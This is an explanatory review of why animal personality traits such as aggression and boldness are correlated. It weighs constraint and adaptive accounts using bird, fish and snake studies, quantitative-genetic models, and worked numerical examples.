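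A delay in changing behavior has the same effect as an unreliable cue. Suppose the animal always knows where it is but spends the first tenth of each stay behaving as it did in the previous place. Its best levels are then 0.9 and 0.1, and it loses 0.09, the same as if it responded instantly to a cue that is right 90 percent of the time.

### Limited plasticity as an adaptation

This result makes the constraint and adaptive accounts harder to tell apart. The animal with the 60 percent cue could reach an aggression of 0 at its nest, which would be best there, but it often shows 0.4 or more because it cannot tell well enough where it is. Selection would favor this behavior. A biologist watching the animal might instead see carryover from contests and conclude that a shared mechanism prevents it from calming down. Sih and colleagues similarly note that prey with poor information about predators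 may do best to stay in or near a refuge even as the predators come and go.

The example so far explains only why an animal is less flexible than it might be. If every animal followed the same best rule, they would all behave alike on average and there would be no syndrome. Animals can vary, however, because their circumstances differ. Suppose that 70 percent of encounters are contests for birds in crowded places, but only 30 percent are for birds elsewhere. Each bird makes the best use of a cue that is right 60 percent of the time. The birds in crowded places should then show aggression of 0.78 when the cue indicates a contest and 0.61 when it indicates the nest. The others should show 0.39 and 0.22. The birds in crowded places are more aggressive in both situations, although no gene or hormone links the two behaviors. If the cue were perfect, all the birds would show aggression of 1 in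 contests and 0 at the nest, and the correlation would disappear.

According to Sih and colleagues, existing theory on plasticity predicts that the best compromise leans toward the environments an animal meets most often, those where selection is strongest, and those of higher quality. For example, if a mistake in a contest were three times as harmful as one at the nest, the best fixed level of aggression would be 0.75 rather than 0.5.

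How well these ideas explain real animals depends on which costs and limits exist. The example can explain an animal with no flexibility at all only if plasticity has a cost, because otherwise even a poor cue is worth following slightly. Biologists have searched hard for costs of plasticity, but Scheiner and Holt report that they have rarely found them. There is better evidence that errors limit plasticity. Sheehy and Laskowski (2023), in *Correlated behavioural plasticities*, describe an experiment in which the alga *Dunaliella salina* lived for 500 generations in water of changing salinity. The salinity varied equally for all the algae but was less predictable for some, and these evolved less plasticity in cell shape and internal structure. Sheehy and Laskowski take this as a sign that the true cost of plasticity may be the occasional badly wrong response, which can be fatal, rather than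 the upkeep of the ability to respond. The experiment is a good test of the principle, but results for an alga's cell shape may not apply to behavior such as aggression in birds.

### When being predictable pays

Dall and colleagues (2004) argued in *The behavioural ecology of personality* that selection can favor consistency when a behavior's payoff depends both on how common the behavior is and on how the individual has behaved before. Both conditions are plausible in social encounters, where animals may remember or watch one another.

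Suppose two birds compete for a perch worth 2 points, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury worth −4. Two birds that fight get −1 each on average, and two birds that hold back get 1 each. If only one fights, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A bird facing a rival that fights half the time at random expects 0.5 whether it fights or holds back, so it has no reason to hold back. A bird facing a rival known always to fight should hold back, and the known fighter then takes the perch without a struggle. The reputation is valuable only if the bird keeps fighting, even when holding back would be better. However, fighters do badly against each other, so their advantage shrinks as they become common, and milder birds can persist beside them.

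This argument explains consistency from one fight to the next more easily than consistency between fighting and feeding or parental care. It would apply across contexts only if rivals judged a bird's willingness to fight by how it behaves elsewhere. Predictability can also be a disadvantage. Sheehy and Laskowski note that animals may behave more variably when predators are about, possibly because this makes them harder to catch. They also describe animals that reward or punish a partner for what it did last time, such as chimpanzees that are more likely to share food with a partner after a friendly grooming session. A partner can learn to predict how such an animal will respond, but the animal still has to adjust its behavior to what the partner does.

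### Why male bluebirds keep fighting

Duckworth concluded from her study of western bluebirds that there are constraints on the evolution of plasticity in aggression. Her evidence is a correlation between aggression at the nest and aggression toward rivals, and a trade-off between fighting rivals and feeding a mate. Even a perfectly flexible male would face this trade-off if both activities take time. But he could defend his nest hard and still ignore rivals that were no threat to him, which fierce defenders among the bluebirds do not seem to do.

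Unreliable cues do not explain male bluebirds' behavior well. A male can presumably tell his mate from a rival, although he may find it harder to tell a male that wants his cavity from one that is passing through. It might be best to err on the side of fighting, because a male that loses his cavity may lose the whole brood, while one that brings too little food loses part of it. But the fiercest males raised the fewest young, which suggests that they did not balance these risks well.

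The count may be incomplete because only a male with a nest can defend one, so the comparison between fierce and mild defenders leaves out any males that never won a cavity. If mild males are less likely to win one, aggression could benefit a male over his lifetime even though it harms him during nesting. Competition for cavities in Montana is intense. Milius reports in Science News that mountain bluebirds were the first to move into the nest boxes people put up there, and that western bluebirds have since been driving them out. Duckworth tested male bluebirds' aggression in eight study areas there from 2001 through 2005.

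In the conference abstract *Evolution of avian personalities*, Duckworth and Sockman found that testosterone levels were unrelated to males' aggression, although a hormone was the obvious candidate for a mechanism that a male cannot switch off. Another shared mechanism is still possible, such as a difference in how the brain responds to testosterone.

Aggressive birds are not necessarily poor parents. In *No Evidence of Trade-offs Between Aggression and Parental Provisioning*, a master's thesis on male song sparrows, Eufemia (2025) found no sign that more aggressive fathers fed their young less. Song sparrows do not nest in cavities, so once males have a territory, they may have less to fight over than males of cavity-nesting species.

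### How much animals do change

Measurements of behavior show that animals are already quite flexible. Bell and colleagues (2009), in *The repeatability of behaviour*, combined estimates of repeatability from many species. Sheehy and Laskowski report the average as about 0.37, so most of the variation comes from the same animal behaving differently at different times. Bell and colleagues also found that repeatability was higher when tests were closer together, so an animal that looks consistent over a week may look less so over a season. Repeatability was also higher in the field than in the laboratory, and mate preference was among the least repeatable behaviors.

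Dochtermann (2023) concludes in *The role of plasticity, trade-offs, and feedbacks in shaping behavioral correlations* that raw (phenotypic) correlations between behaviors owe more to reversible changes that happen together than to syndromes. When both behaviors have a repeatability of 0.37, the formula for a raw correlation gives a weight of 0.37 to the correlation between individuals and 0.63 to the correlation within individuals.

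How much each correlation contributes to the raw correlation depends on its strength as well as its weight. When both repeatabilities are 0.37, the correlation between individuals contributes more than the one within them if it is more than 1.7 times as strong. But syndromes are usually weak. Sheehy and Laskowski put the typical correlation between animals' average behaviors at about 0.20, which would add only about 0.07 to the raw correlation.

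This weakens the claim that animals cannot adjust their behavior, but it leaves open whether they can adjust each behavior separately. A fish that grows bolder whenever it grows more aggressive is flexible, but its boldness and aggression still change together. Biologists who estimate such within-individual correlations often discard them as a nuisance when measuring the syndrome, and Dochtermann urges them to study these correlations in their own right.

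Time or energy spent on one behavior is unavailable for another, and this trade-off could explain why behaviors change together. Dochtermann finds that simple trade-offs between pairs of behaviors do not fit the observed correlations, and instead proposes feedback between behavior and the animal's internal state. An earlier version, *The role of trade-offs and feedbacks in shaping integrated plasticity*, identifies that state as available energy. An animal with plenty of energy might both explore and fight more. Finding food while exploring would then increase both behaviors, while using up energy in fighting would reduce both. According to Sheehy and Laskowski, even modest feedback of this kind can make two behaviors change together in the model, and the direction depends on whether the feedback is positive or negative. They also cite a meta-analysis in which such states explained only about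 5 percent of the differences between individuals. Energy may therefore explain short-term changes in an animal's behavior better than it explains lasting differences between individuals.

### Animals that adjust several behaviors at once

Sheehy and Laskowski also ask whether an animal that adjusts one behavior a lot adjusts others a lot. Biologists describe each animal with a reaction norm, a line that shows how its behavior changes with some feature of the environment. The height of the line is the animal's average behavior and the slope is its plasticity, so the plasticities of two behaviors are correlated if their slopes are correlated across animals.

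Such a correlation would be useful where conditions demand several changes at once. When the days lengthen in spring, a male bird may need to change his diet, defend a territory and start singing, and he may do badly if he misses any one of these changes. The most successful male sage grouse adjusted both the rate of their courtship displays and the quality of their calls. A meta-analysis of tadpoles found that families with strong behavioral responses to predators generally had strong bodily responses too, though the two could also occur separately.

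Correlated plasticity might produce syndromes. If one cue regularly changes two behaviors together and the combination is beneficial, selection can gradually fix the link until it no longer depends on the cue. Sheehy and Laskowski suggest this as a possible reason why syndromes vary between populations. Guppies raised with unfamiliar predators, for example, showed stronger correlations between behaviors within a single generation.

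The constraint account predicts correlated slopes for a different reason. Mitchell and Houslay (2020), in *Context-dependent trait covariances*, reason that a syndrome should stay stable across environments if its traits are directly linked. If every animal's boldness is always half its aggression, any change in conditions that raises an animal's aggression by 2 must raise its boldness by 1. The animals that change most in one behavior will therefore change most in the other.

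Direct tests in fish have mostly failed to find that some individuals are more plastic in general. *Are some individuals generally more behaviorally plastic than others?* (2018), an experiment with sailfin mollies, compared how quickly males reversed a learned choice, how much their personality scores changed in front of an audience, and how much their mating behavior changed when competitors were present. The results contradicted the idea.

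Singh and Bhat (2026), in *Behavioral trait (co)variances and plasticity in response to turbidity in wild zebrafish*, ran a larger test on 84 wild-caught fish. Half had spent a month in clear water and half in water clouded with clay. Singh and Bhat then tested every fish in both kinds of water and repeated the tests two days later. They measured how long each fish took to leave a refuge, how many squares of the tank floor it crossed, and how many times it attacked a mirror. Fish differed widely in how much they adjusted each behavior, but those that adjusted one behavior more did not reliably adjust the others more.

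The fish from clear water had one syndrome, in which the more active ones left the refuge sooner. The fish from cloudy water had no syndrome, but within individuals, aggression and boldness scores rose and fell together (a correlation of about 0.26). Singh and Bhat interpret this as coordinated adjustment under stress. However, their boldness score is the time a fish spent hiding, so a high score means a shy fish. Taken at face value, the result means that a fish attacked the mirror more when it had been slower to come out, the opposite of the usual link between boldness and aggression.

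The fish from cloudy water were also less consistent. The repeatability of their boldness across the two kinds of water was 0.36, compared with 0.75 for the fish from clear water. Singh and Bhat interpret this as greater flexibility, which would be surprising if poor information favors a steadier response. But repeatability also falls when behavior becomes more erratic, and two tests in each kind of water are too few to tell adjustment from noise. Almost half of the boldness trials ended at the five-minute limit with the fish still hiding, which makes differences among the shyest fish harder to measure.

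Sheehy and Laskowski suggest an experiment with guppies, which fight less with fish they know and are more willing to approach a predator with them. Both behaviors therefore depend on recognizing a familiar fish. Researchers would measure both behaviors in each guppy with partners of increasing familiarity, then repeat the tests after blocking either the smell or the sight of the partner. If the guppies that adjust one behavior most also adjust the other most, and blocking one sense weakens both adjustments, the ability to recognize a partner probably links the two behaviors.

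## How shared genes and hormones can hold behaviors together

An animal will have trouble adjusting two behaviors separately if one ability or hormone governs both. Whether a population can evolve one behavior without the other depends on how its genes produce the link, so a genetic correlation alone is not enough to tell.

### The same correlation from different genes

Two imaginary populations of fish each have a genetic correlation of 0.6 between boldness and aggression. In one, the cause is linkage disequilibrium. One gene affects only boldness and another affects only aggression. Each gene has a variant that raises its trait, and half of all eggs and sperm carry it. If the variants were independent, a quarter would carry both. Because selection has long favored bold, aggressive fish, 40 percent carry both, 40 percent carry neither, and 10 percent carry each of the two mixed combinations.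 The excess over a quarter, divided by its largest possible value, gives the correlation: (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.6.

In the other population, pleiotropy causes the correlation. Ten genes affect both behaviors equally strongly. At eight of them, the variant that raises boldness also raises aggression, and at the other two it lowers aggression. The correlation is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. If the split were five and five, the correlation would be zero even though every gene affected both behaviors, so uncorrelated behaviors may still share genes.

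Once selection stops favoring the combination, recombination breaks down the correlation in the population with linkage disequilibrium, while the correlation caused by pleiotropy lasts. But Dochtermann and Dingemanse note that recombination rarely separates genes that sit close together on a chromosome or inside an inversion (a stretch of chromosome that has flipped around). They expect correlations caused by such genes to last much as pleiotropic ones do.

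### Raising one hormone in wild juncos

Hormones are a plausible source of pleiotropy because they travel in the blood to many organs. Testosterone reaches the brain, muscles and gonads, where it binds to the androgen receptor, a protein that then turns particular genes on or off. The enzyme aromatase can also convert testosterone into estradiol, which acts through its own receptors. A gene that raised testosterone output could therefore affect courtship, fighting and parental care at once. Wittman, Robinson and colleagues (2021) call one hormone's influence on several traits "hormonal pleiotropy" in *Hormonal pleiotropy structures genetic covariance*.

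The best-known field tests are on the dark-eyed junco (*Junco hyemalis*), a North American songbird whose males usually pair with one female and help feed the young. A male's testosterone normally peaks in early spring, when he is winning a territory and a mate, and then declines. Ketterson, Nolan and colleagues (1992), in *Testosterone and Avian Life Histories*, kept it high in some males by placing a small tube of testosterone under their skin while the females were incubating. Control males received an empty tube. In a pilot year, all six males received the hormone; after that, a coin toss decided each male's treatment. The treated males averaged 6.4 nanograms of testosterone per milliliter of blood, about the natural spring peak, compared with 2.1 in the controls. Observers who did not know which males had received the hormone then watched the nests.

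| Age of nestlings | Feeding trips per hour, treated males | Feeding trips per hour, control males | Trips by treated males' mates | Trips by control males' mates | Treated males' share of the pair's trips | Control males' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 days | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 33% | 55% |
| 4–7 days | 3.2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 31% | 52% |
| 8–10 days | 2.9 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 5.2 | 23% | 47% |

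Treated males fed their young less, but their mates compensated, so both groups of nestlings received about the same number of visits. Treated males also sang more, although this result was statistically weaker. They often sang quietly from low perches near the nest, whereas unmated males advertise at full volume from high in the trees. In *Using Hormones to Explore Adaptation and Constraint in a Songbird*, a conference abstract covering 13 years of this work, Ketterson, Nolan and colleagues report that treated males also ranged more widely and were more attractive to females.

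One signal therefore changed several behaviors in ways that help a male win mates but reduce his care for his young. The experiment doesn't show that testosterone acts on each behavior directly. A male that sings more and travels farther has less time to collect food, so the hormone might affect feeding only by changing how he spends his day.

### What the extra testosterone cost

In their 1992 study, Ketterson and colleagues found no harm from the treatment. They compared nine measures related to reproductive success, including the nestlings' growth, the females' weight, the size of the next clutch and the adults' return the following year, and none differed significantly. Pairs with a treated male had 3.1 young at ten days, and control pairs had 3.3. The next year, 22 of 32 treated males returned, compared with 15 of 29 control males.

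These comparisons were weak tests. Of six measures taken at or after day 10, only the weights of nestlings and their mothers were precise enough to reveal a 10 percent difference reliably. The researchers also removed the young at ten days, to imitate a predator, and reared them by hand. In an earlier experiment, they had caged the fathers and found that unaided females lost many more young after the chicks left the nest. The 1992 study therefore ended just before a father's help seems to matter most.

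Reed, Clark and colleagues (2006), in *Physiological Effects on Demography*, followed treated and control males over nine breeding seasons and combined the effects in a population model. Treated males were less likely to survive, but they fathered more offspring with other males' mates, and their overall fitness was higher than the controls'. Their own nests succeeded as often as the controls', but their young were smaller, and smaller young survived less well after leaving the nest. Treated young males attracted older, more experienced females than they otherwise would have, but these pairs reproduced poorly.

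This result is hard to explain as a simple constraint. In *Adaptation, Exaptation, and Constraint*, Ketterson and Nolan (1999) propose that the link between traits is a constraint if changing one trait alone would increase fitness, but changing the hormone, and with it the whole set of traits, lowers fitness. In the male juncos, changing the whole set raised fitness. Reduced parental care lowered their fitness, but by less than extra matings raised it. In Duckworth's western bluebirds, by contrast, aggressive males did not make up their losses by fathering young in other males' nests.

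If males with long-lasting high testosterone do better, it is unclear why selection has not already produced them. Reed and colleagues suggest that the natural pattern may be constrained, and that harm to mates and offspring might stop a high-testosterone type from spreading if it arose. Effects on females may also limit selection for high testosterone in males. Lipshutz, George and colleagues, in *Evaluating testosterone as a phenotypic integrator*, note that species in which males have high testosterone tend to have females with high testosterone too. This suggests that selection on males also changes females, for which the best level may be lower. An experiment that implants only males does not measure any such harm to their daughters.

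Males also differ naturally in how far their testosterone rises after an injection of GnRH, the brain hormone that starts the chain of signals leading to testosterone. *Phenotypic integration of testosterone-mediated characters across distinct subspecies of the Dark-eyed Junco*, a conference abstract by Bergeon Burns, Cain and Ketterson, reports that this response is consistent within individuals and correlates with aggression and with the amount of white in the tail, an ornament. According to the McGlothlin Lab's *Evolutionary physiology*, such short surges also correlate with parental behavior and seem to underlie the trade-off between seeking mates and caring for young.

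The same group found strong stabilizing selection on testosterone production, which means that males near the middle of the range survived and reproduced best. The group concluded that selection favors a stable combination of traits and should preserve the hormonal link. This doesn't necessarily contradict Reed and colleagues, because an implant that keeps testosterone at its peak for weeks differs from a natural surge. But we would also expect stabilizing selection if testosterone were a compromise between traits that would serve males better if they could vary independently. A male with an intermediate surge may do better than his neighbors but still worse than a male that could both fight hard and feed his chicks often.

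### Whether tissues can set their own sensitivity

Such a male could evolve without any change in his blood testosterone. If the brain cells that control feeding had fewer androgen receptors, they would respond less to the hormone, while those that control fighting would respond as before. In 2007 the biologist Michaela Hau contrasted two views of how easily this happens. In the "evolutionary constraint" view, hormone levels, receptors and enzymes are tightly linked and evolve together, while in the "evolutionary potential" view, each can evolve separately. In 2009 Ellen Ketterson and others similarly contrasted phenotypic integration with phenotypic independence. Hau and Ketterson's group both treated the two views as ends of a continuum.

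Lipshutz and colleagues looked for these tight links in wild female tree swallows by comparing testosterone levels with the activity of the androgen receptor gene in muscle, spleen, ovary and four brain regions. If sensitivity to testosterone is a single property of an animal, an individual with many receptors in one tissue should have many in the others. Instead, the gene's activity in each tissue mostly varied independently. The links also changed with the breeding season. For example, while females were claiming territories, testosterone rose together with the gene's activity in the flight muscle, the ovary and one brain region involved in social behavior.

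Results in dark-eyed juncos were similar. Within some brain regions, the activity of the genes for the androgen receptor, the estrogen receptor and aromatase rose and fell together, but it showed little coordination between regions or with testosterone in the blood. The chain of signals that controls testosterone was also loosely connected. The amount of luteinizing hormone a male's pituitary released after a GnRH injection did not predict how much testosterone his testes produced. Lipshutz and colleagues concluded that support for integration was limited.

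They also point out that their method could miss an effect of testosterone. They looked for behaviors that increased steadily with the hormone, but it may work more like a switch. If any level above a threshold has the full effect, differences in testosterone among breeding males would predict little about their behavior, even if the hormone switched on several behaviors together each spring. Testosterone may also act this way in western bluebirds, whose aggression was unrelated to their testosterone levels. This would explain why birds change several behaviors with the season, but not why some males are always more aggressive than others.

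Comparisons between species give the clearest evidence that sensitivity to hormones can evolve separately in different tissues. Male Bornean rock frogs that signal by waving a foot have more androgen receptor activity in the leg muscles and spinal cord than frogs of species that do not wave, but no more in the brain or larynx. Among manakins, small tropical birds, species with more complex courtship displays have more androgen receptor activity in a wing muscle they use in those displays.

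Species can differ in whether testosterone controls their aggression. *Endocrine mechanisms, behavioral phenotypes and plasticity* compares four songbirds that defend territories in and out of the breeding season. Aggression in the breeding season depends on testosterone in the European robin, the European stonechat and the western song sparrow, but not in the black redstart. Outside the breeding season, it depends on testosterone only in the song sparrow. Evidently, a species can keep a behavior after it stops depending on a hormone.

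An artificial selection experiment shows that traits linked by shared hormones can separate quickly. In the butterfly *Bicyclus anynana*, the same group of hormones controls pupal development time and wing pattern, and the two traits are strongly genetically correlated. *On the fate of seasonally plastic traits in a rainforest butterfly* reports that each trait also has its own genetic variation, and that selecting on the two in opposite directions uncoupled them. Neither trait is a behavior, but the result shows that a shared hormone need not be a lasting constraint.

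Some syndromes have no known hormone behind them. In *Do Females in a Unisexual-Bisexual Species Complex Differ in Their Behavioral Syndromes* (2021), Muraco, Monroe and colleagues tested 40 female sailfin mollies and 40 Amazon mollies, an all-female species that arose as a hybrid of the sailfin and another molly. In both species, more active fish explored more. Cortisol, a stress hormone and an obvious candidate for the shared mechanism, was unrelated to a fish's behavior. Muraco and colleagues favor a constraint explanation because the two species share much of their genome, but they could not rule out similar selection on both.

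### How a correlation bends the response to selection

A correlation that selection can break may still slow evolution in the meantime. Biologists calculate the size of this effect with an equation that the geneticist Russell Lande published in 1979:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Here Δz̄ is the change in each trait's average over one generation, and G is the table of inherited variances and covariances. The selection gradient β is the strength of direct selection on each trait, or how much fitness changes with that trait when the others stay the same.

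Suppose a female spider's aggression toward prey and her aggression toward suitors each have a genetic variance of 1, and the covariance between them is 0.6. The change in each trait is then its own selection gradient plus 0.6 times the gradient on the other trait.

| Selection on (prey aggression, suitor aggression) | Change with covariance 0.6 | Change with no covariance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0.6) | (1, 0) |
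| (1, 1) | (1.6, 1.6) | (1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | (0.4, −0.4) | (1, −1) |
| (1, −0.6) | (0.64, 0) | (1, −0.6) |

In the first row, selection favors only aggression toward prey, but aggression toward suitors also rises. This is the correlated response behind the spillover hypothesis. When selection favors raising both traits, the covariance speeds up the response. When selection favors females that are fierce toward prey but gentle toward suitors, both traits move in the favored direction at 40 percent of their speed without the covariance, so a change that would take two generations takes five. With a covariance of 1, this selection would produce no change.

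In the last row, aggression toward prey increases while aggression toward suitors stays the same. This requires selection against aggression toward suitors with a strength of 0.6, which cancels the correlated response but also reduces the gain in aggression toward prey from 1 to 0.64. In nature, this opposing selection could develop by itself. As females become more aggressive toward suitors, more of them fail to mate, so selection against the trait strengthens until it balances the correlated response. If it strengthens by 0.3 for every unit above the best level, the balance comes at two units above it (0.3 × 2 = 0.6). Females will remain too aggressive toward suitors for as long as selection favors greater aggression toward prey.

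Once aggression toward prey reaches its best level, however, selection on it stops and aggression toward suitors falls back. If the G matrix stays the same and each trait has a single best level, a genetic correlation below 1 delays the best combination but doesn't prevent it. Lande's equation therefore gives less support to the strong form of the constraint account than to a weaker one, in which harmful carryover appears while a population is still adapting.

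### Autonomy

The cost of holding other traits in place differs from one direction of selection to another. In 2008 Thomas Hansen and David Houle proposed a way to measure it. For selection of strength 1 in a direction b, they calculate the response along that direction, called evolvability, and the response along it when selection allows no change in any other direction, called conditional evolvability. Autonomy is the conditional figure divided by the unconditional one:

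- evolvability: e = bᵀGb
- conditional evolvability: c = 1 / (bᵀG⁻¹b)
- autonomy: a = c / e

An autonomy of 1 means that holding everything else in place costs nothing, and 0 means that it leaves no response at all. For the spiders, the figures are:

| Direction of selection | Evolvability | Conditional evolvability | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiercer toward prey only | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Fiercer toward both | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
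| Fiercer toward prey, gentler toward suitors | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Average over all directions | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the table, average evolvability is 1, as it would be without any covariance, because the correlation speeds up responses in some directions as much as it slows them in others. The correlation does reduce the response that remains when nothing else may change. Autonomy is 1 in the direction that matters most to the constraint account, fiercer toward prey and gentler toward suitors, even though evolution there is slow. This is because selection in that direction produces no sideways change that would have to be prevented.

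For two traits with equal variances and a genetic correlation r, average autonomy is √(1 − r²). As r rises, autonomy falls slowly at first and then steeply, from 0.95 at r = 0.3 to 0.8 at r = 0.6 and 0.44 at r = 0.9.

### Measuring the constraint on behavior

Dochtermann and Dingemanse used autonomy to calculate their figure of 33 percent for the constraint on behavior. They searched about 900 articles and collected every genetic correlation between behaviors, significant or not. Keeping only the significant ones would have exaggerated the constraint. They dropped seven matrices containing impossible correlations, with absolute values of 1 or more, which can arise when samples are small. This left 35 matrices from 15 studies, with two to six behaviors in each matrix.

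Even if behaviors are genetically independent, chance will produce some correlation in a finite sample and lower the estimate of autonomy below 1. To correct for this, Dochtermann and Dingemanse simulated 1,000 data sets of the same size with no true covariance for each matrix, then divided the observed autonomy by the simulated average. For one population of three-spined sticklebacks, this raised autonomy from 0.455 to 0.485. They then averaged across the studies with a model that accounted for relationships between species and for studies that contributed several matrices.

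Mean autonomy was 0.67, with a standard error of 0.08. This was significantly below 1 and amounts to a constraint of 33 percent. For comparison, average genetic correlations in a 1996 review by Derek Roff were 0.47 for body measurements and 0.53 for life-history traits such as growth and fecundity. These correspond to autonomies of 0.87 and 0.82, or constraints of 13 and 18 percent.

The 33 percent means that, on average, about a third of the response disappears if selection also has to keep every other combination of the behaviors where it is. Behavior does not evolve a third more slowly on average, because correlations leave the average speed unchanged, as the spider example shows. Losing a third of the response would be a substantial constraint, and two behaviors would need a genetic correlation of about 0.74 to produce it.

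The estimate is also uncertain because it comes from only fifteen studies. Four are on three-spined sticklebacks, and the great tit is the only other species with more than one. Dochtermann and Dingemanse say they cannot draw strong conclusions about differences between groups of animals. The standard error of 0.08 gives a 95 percent range of roughly 0.49 to 0.85, which includes the figure for life-history traits.

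The comparison with other traits is weaker still, because the two figures were calculated differently. The figure for behavior is an average of autonomies, while the figure for other traits is the autonomy of an average correlation. The second method gives a higher figure because autonomy falls steeply at high correlations. For example, if half of a group of trait pairs had a correlation of 0.1 and half had 0.9, their average autonomy would be about 0.72, but converting their average correlation of 0.5 would give 0.87. The constraint would then appear to be 13 percent instead of 28 percent. Behavior may therefore be no more constrained than body size or fecundity, and Dochtermann and Dingemanse claim only that the constraints are similar and potentially greater.

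Autonomy also measures only potential constraint, because it averages over all directions of selection and a real population experiences only some of them. Dochtermann and Dingemanse cite a 1996 study by Dolph Schluter in which genetic variation mostly lay in the direction that selection already favored, so the correlations helped adaptation. McGlothlin, Kobiela and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive radiation along a deeply conserved genetic line of least resistance*, describe *Anolis* lizards diversifying along the direction in which they have the most genetic variation. An average of all directions would count the same correlations as a constraint. Dochtermann and Dingemanse defend the average by arguing that selection can change direction, and the average does suit questions about how a population would cope with a new environment.

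Lande's equation predicts change over many generations only if G stays the same, but selection can change G and even strengthen the correlation. In the imaginary fish with ten pleiotropic genes, selection for bold, placid animals can act only on the two genes whose variants raise boldness and lower aggression. At the other eight, the benefit of one effect cancels the harm of the other. Once every fish carries the favored variants of those two genes, the genetic correlation has risen from 0.6 to 1, and the response stops until mutation supplies new variation.

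The outcome therefore depends on how many genes can change one behavior without changing the other. A gene that changes how much testosterone the testes release is unlikely to be one of them, but a gene that changes the number of receptors in a single brain region might be. The loose coordination between tissues in swallows and juncos suggests that such tissue-specific variation may be common, but no one can be sure until breeding experiments show that the differences between individuals are inherited.

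## How selection can favor combinations of behaviors

Selection can break up a syndrome when genes can change one behavior without the other. The adaptive account depends on the reverse process, in which selection brings together behaviors that no shared gene or hormone connects. This can happen when one trait's effect on fitness depends on the level of another, for example if boldness helps an aggressive fish but harms an unaggressive one. Biologists call this correlational selection.

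### Fitness as a surface

In 1983 Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold showed how to measure correlational selection. Imagine a map with boldness along one edge and aggression along the other, where the height of the ground at each point is the expected fitness of an animal with that combination. A regression estimates the shape of this surface from the traits and fitness of individual animals:

w = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + ½γ₁₁z₁² + ½γ₂₂z₂² + γ₁₂z₁z₂ + ε

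Here w is an animal's fitness relative to the population average, and z₁ and z₂ are its trait scores, measured from their averages. α is a constant, and ε is the part of fitness that the traits do not explain. β₁ and β₂ are the selection gradients that also appear in Lande's equation. γ₁₁ and γ₂₂ describe how the fitness surface curves along each trait, and are negative when animals with intermediate scores do best. γ₁₂, the coefficient of the cross-product z₁z₂, measures correlational selection. If γ₁₂ is positive, an animal gains fitness when both traits are above average or both are below, and loses it when one is above and the other below.

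Selection can favor two traits without being correlational. Suppose boldness and aggression each add 0.2 to a fish's baseline fitness of 1, whatever the other trait is, while shyness and placidity each subtract 0.2. Bold, aggressive fish then have the highest fitness, 1.4. Selection makes both traits more common, but it doesn't make them positively correlated. If all four traits start out equally common and boldness is unrelated to aggression, the correlation between the two after one round of selection is −0.04.

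### How fast a correlation builds and fades

Now let the fish's fitness depend only on the combination. Write a = +1 for a bold fish and −1 for a shy one, and b = +1 for an aggressive fish and −1 for a placid one, with fitness

w = 1 + 0.2ab.

One gene sets boldness and another sets aggression. The genes are unlinked (far apart or on different chromosomes), so offspring inherit them independently. For simplicity, each fish carries one copy of each gene, and all four combinations start out equally common.

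The matched fish (bold and aggressive, or shy and placid) have a fitness of 1.2, and the mismatched fish have a fitness of 0.8. After one round of selection, each matched combination makes up 30 percent of the survivors and each mismatched one 20 percent. The correlation is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.2, although boldness and aggression are each no more common than before.

When the survivors breed, half of their offspring inherit both genes from the same parent and keep that parent's combination. The other half inherit one gene from each parent, and the two parents' variants are uncorrelated, so recombination halves the correlation to 0.1. In the next generation, selection raises it to 0.29 and recombination cuts it to 0.15. Under constant selection, the correlation settles at about 0.19 at the start of each generation and 0.37 after selection. If selection stops, the correlation halves every generation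 and is below 0.01 after five.

Stronger selection does not help much. Even if every mismatched fish died, the correlation at the start of a generation would be only 0.5. The distance between the genes matters far more:

| Chance that recombination separates the two genes | Correlation at the start of a generation under constant selection | Generations for the correlation to halve once selection stops |
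|---|---|---|
| 50% (unlinked) | 0.19 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 7 |
| 1% | 0.97 | 69 |

Real behaviors are only partly inherited, so selection on them would affect the genes less than it does here. Correlational selection on unlinked genes is therefore not enough to produce a strong, lasting genetic correlation between two behaviors. In a review, Svensson et al. (2021) similarly conclude that such changes may be transient unless the selection persists.

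### How a link can last

One way to keep a combination of behaviors together is to stop recombination between the genes behind it. Males of the ruff, a wading bird, come in three forms. Dark-plumed males hold territories, light-plumed "satellites" do not, and "faeders" look like females and sneak matings. A single large inversion, which Svensson et al. describe as a "supergene", holds together the genes for each set of plumage and behavior. Mating between similar animals can also preserve a correlation between unlinked genes, because recombination cannot break up a combination that both parents carry.

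Pleiotropy is another solution, and selection can create it. James Cheverud argued in the 1980s that genetic correlations should come to match the way traits work together. This can happen through modifier genes, which change the effects of other genes. Suppose a new variant in the fish makes the boldness gene control aggression too, so the two behaviors match in every carrier. Carriers have a fitness of 1.2, while the average in the settled population is about 1.04, so the modifier has an advantage of about 16 percent and should spread. Once every fish carries it, recombination cannot separate the two behaviors.

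The same process can also remove the link. If the environment changes and mismatched fish do better (w = 1 − 0.2ab), every fish now has a fitness of 0.8. A variant that stops the boldness gene from affecting aggression would give its carriers an average fitness of 1, a 25 percent advantage, if the old aggression gene still has both variants. A harmful pleiotropic link should therefore disappear if such a variant exists.

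A more flexible system for controlling behavior may not be possible, or it may be hard to evolve. Wolf, van Doorn and colleagues point out in *The Evolution of Animal Personalities* that such a system, for example a new hormonal pathway, may need several mutations, and the intermediate stages may do worse than the present system. Selection would then keep the existing link between behaviors even though a better arrangement is possible.

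Svensson et al. report some evidence that selection reshapes genetic links between traits. In mutation-accumulation experiments, where new mutations build up under little selection, single mutations tend to affect many traits, an effect called pleiotropy. Pleiotropy is weaker in the variation that populations carry, which suggests that selection removes many mutations with harmful side effects. In the white campion, a plant with separate sexes, artificial selection on combinations of male and female flower traits broke down the genetic correlation between the sexes in a few generations. Svensson et al. attribute this correlation to linkage disequilibrium. In another plant, correlations stayed very stable over several generations, as pleiotropy would predict. Results from flowers may not apply to behavior, however.

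### Stripes and escape in garter snakes

One of the first measurements of correlational selection in a wild population came from the northwestern garter snake, *Thamnophis ordinoides*. Some of these snakes have three bright stripes, while others are spotted or plain. When chased, some crawl straight ahead, and others repeatedly reverse direction. *Genetic correlations between morphology and antipredator behaviour in natural populations* (Edmund Brodie, 1989) reported that the two traits are genetically correlated, with more striping associated with fewer reversals.

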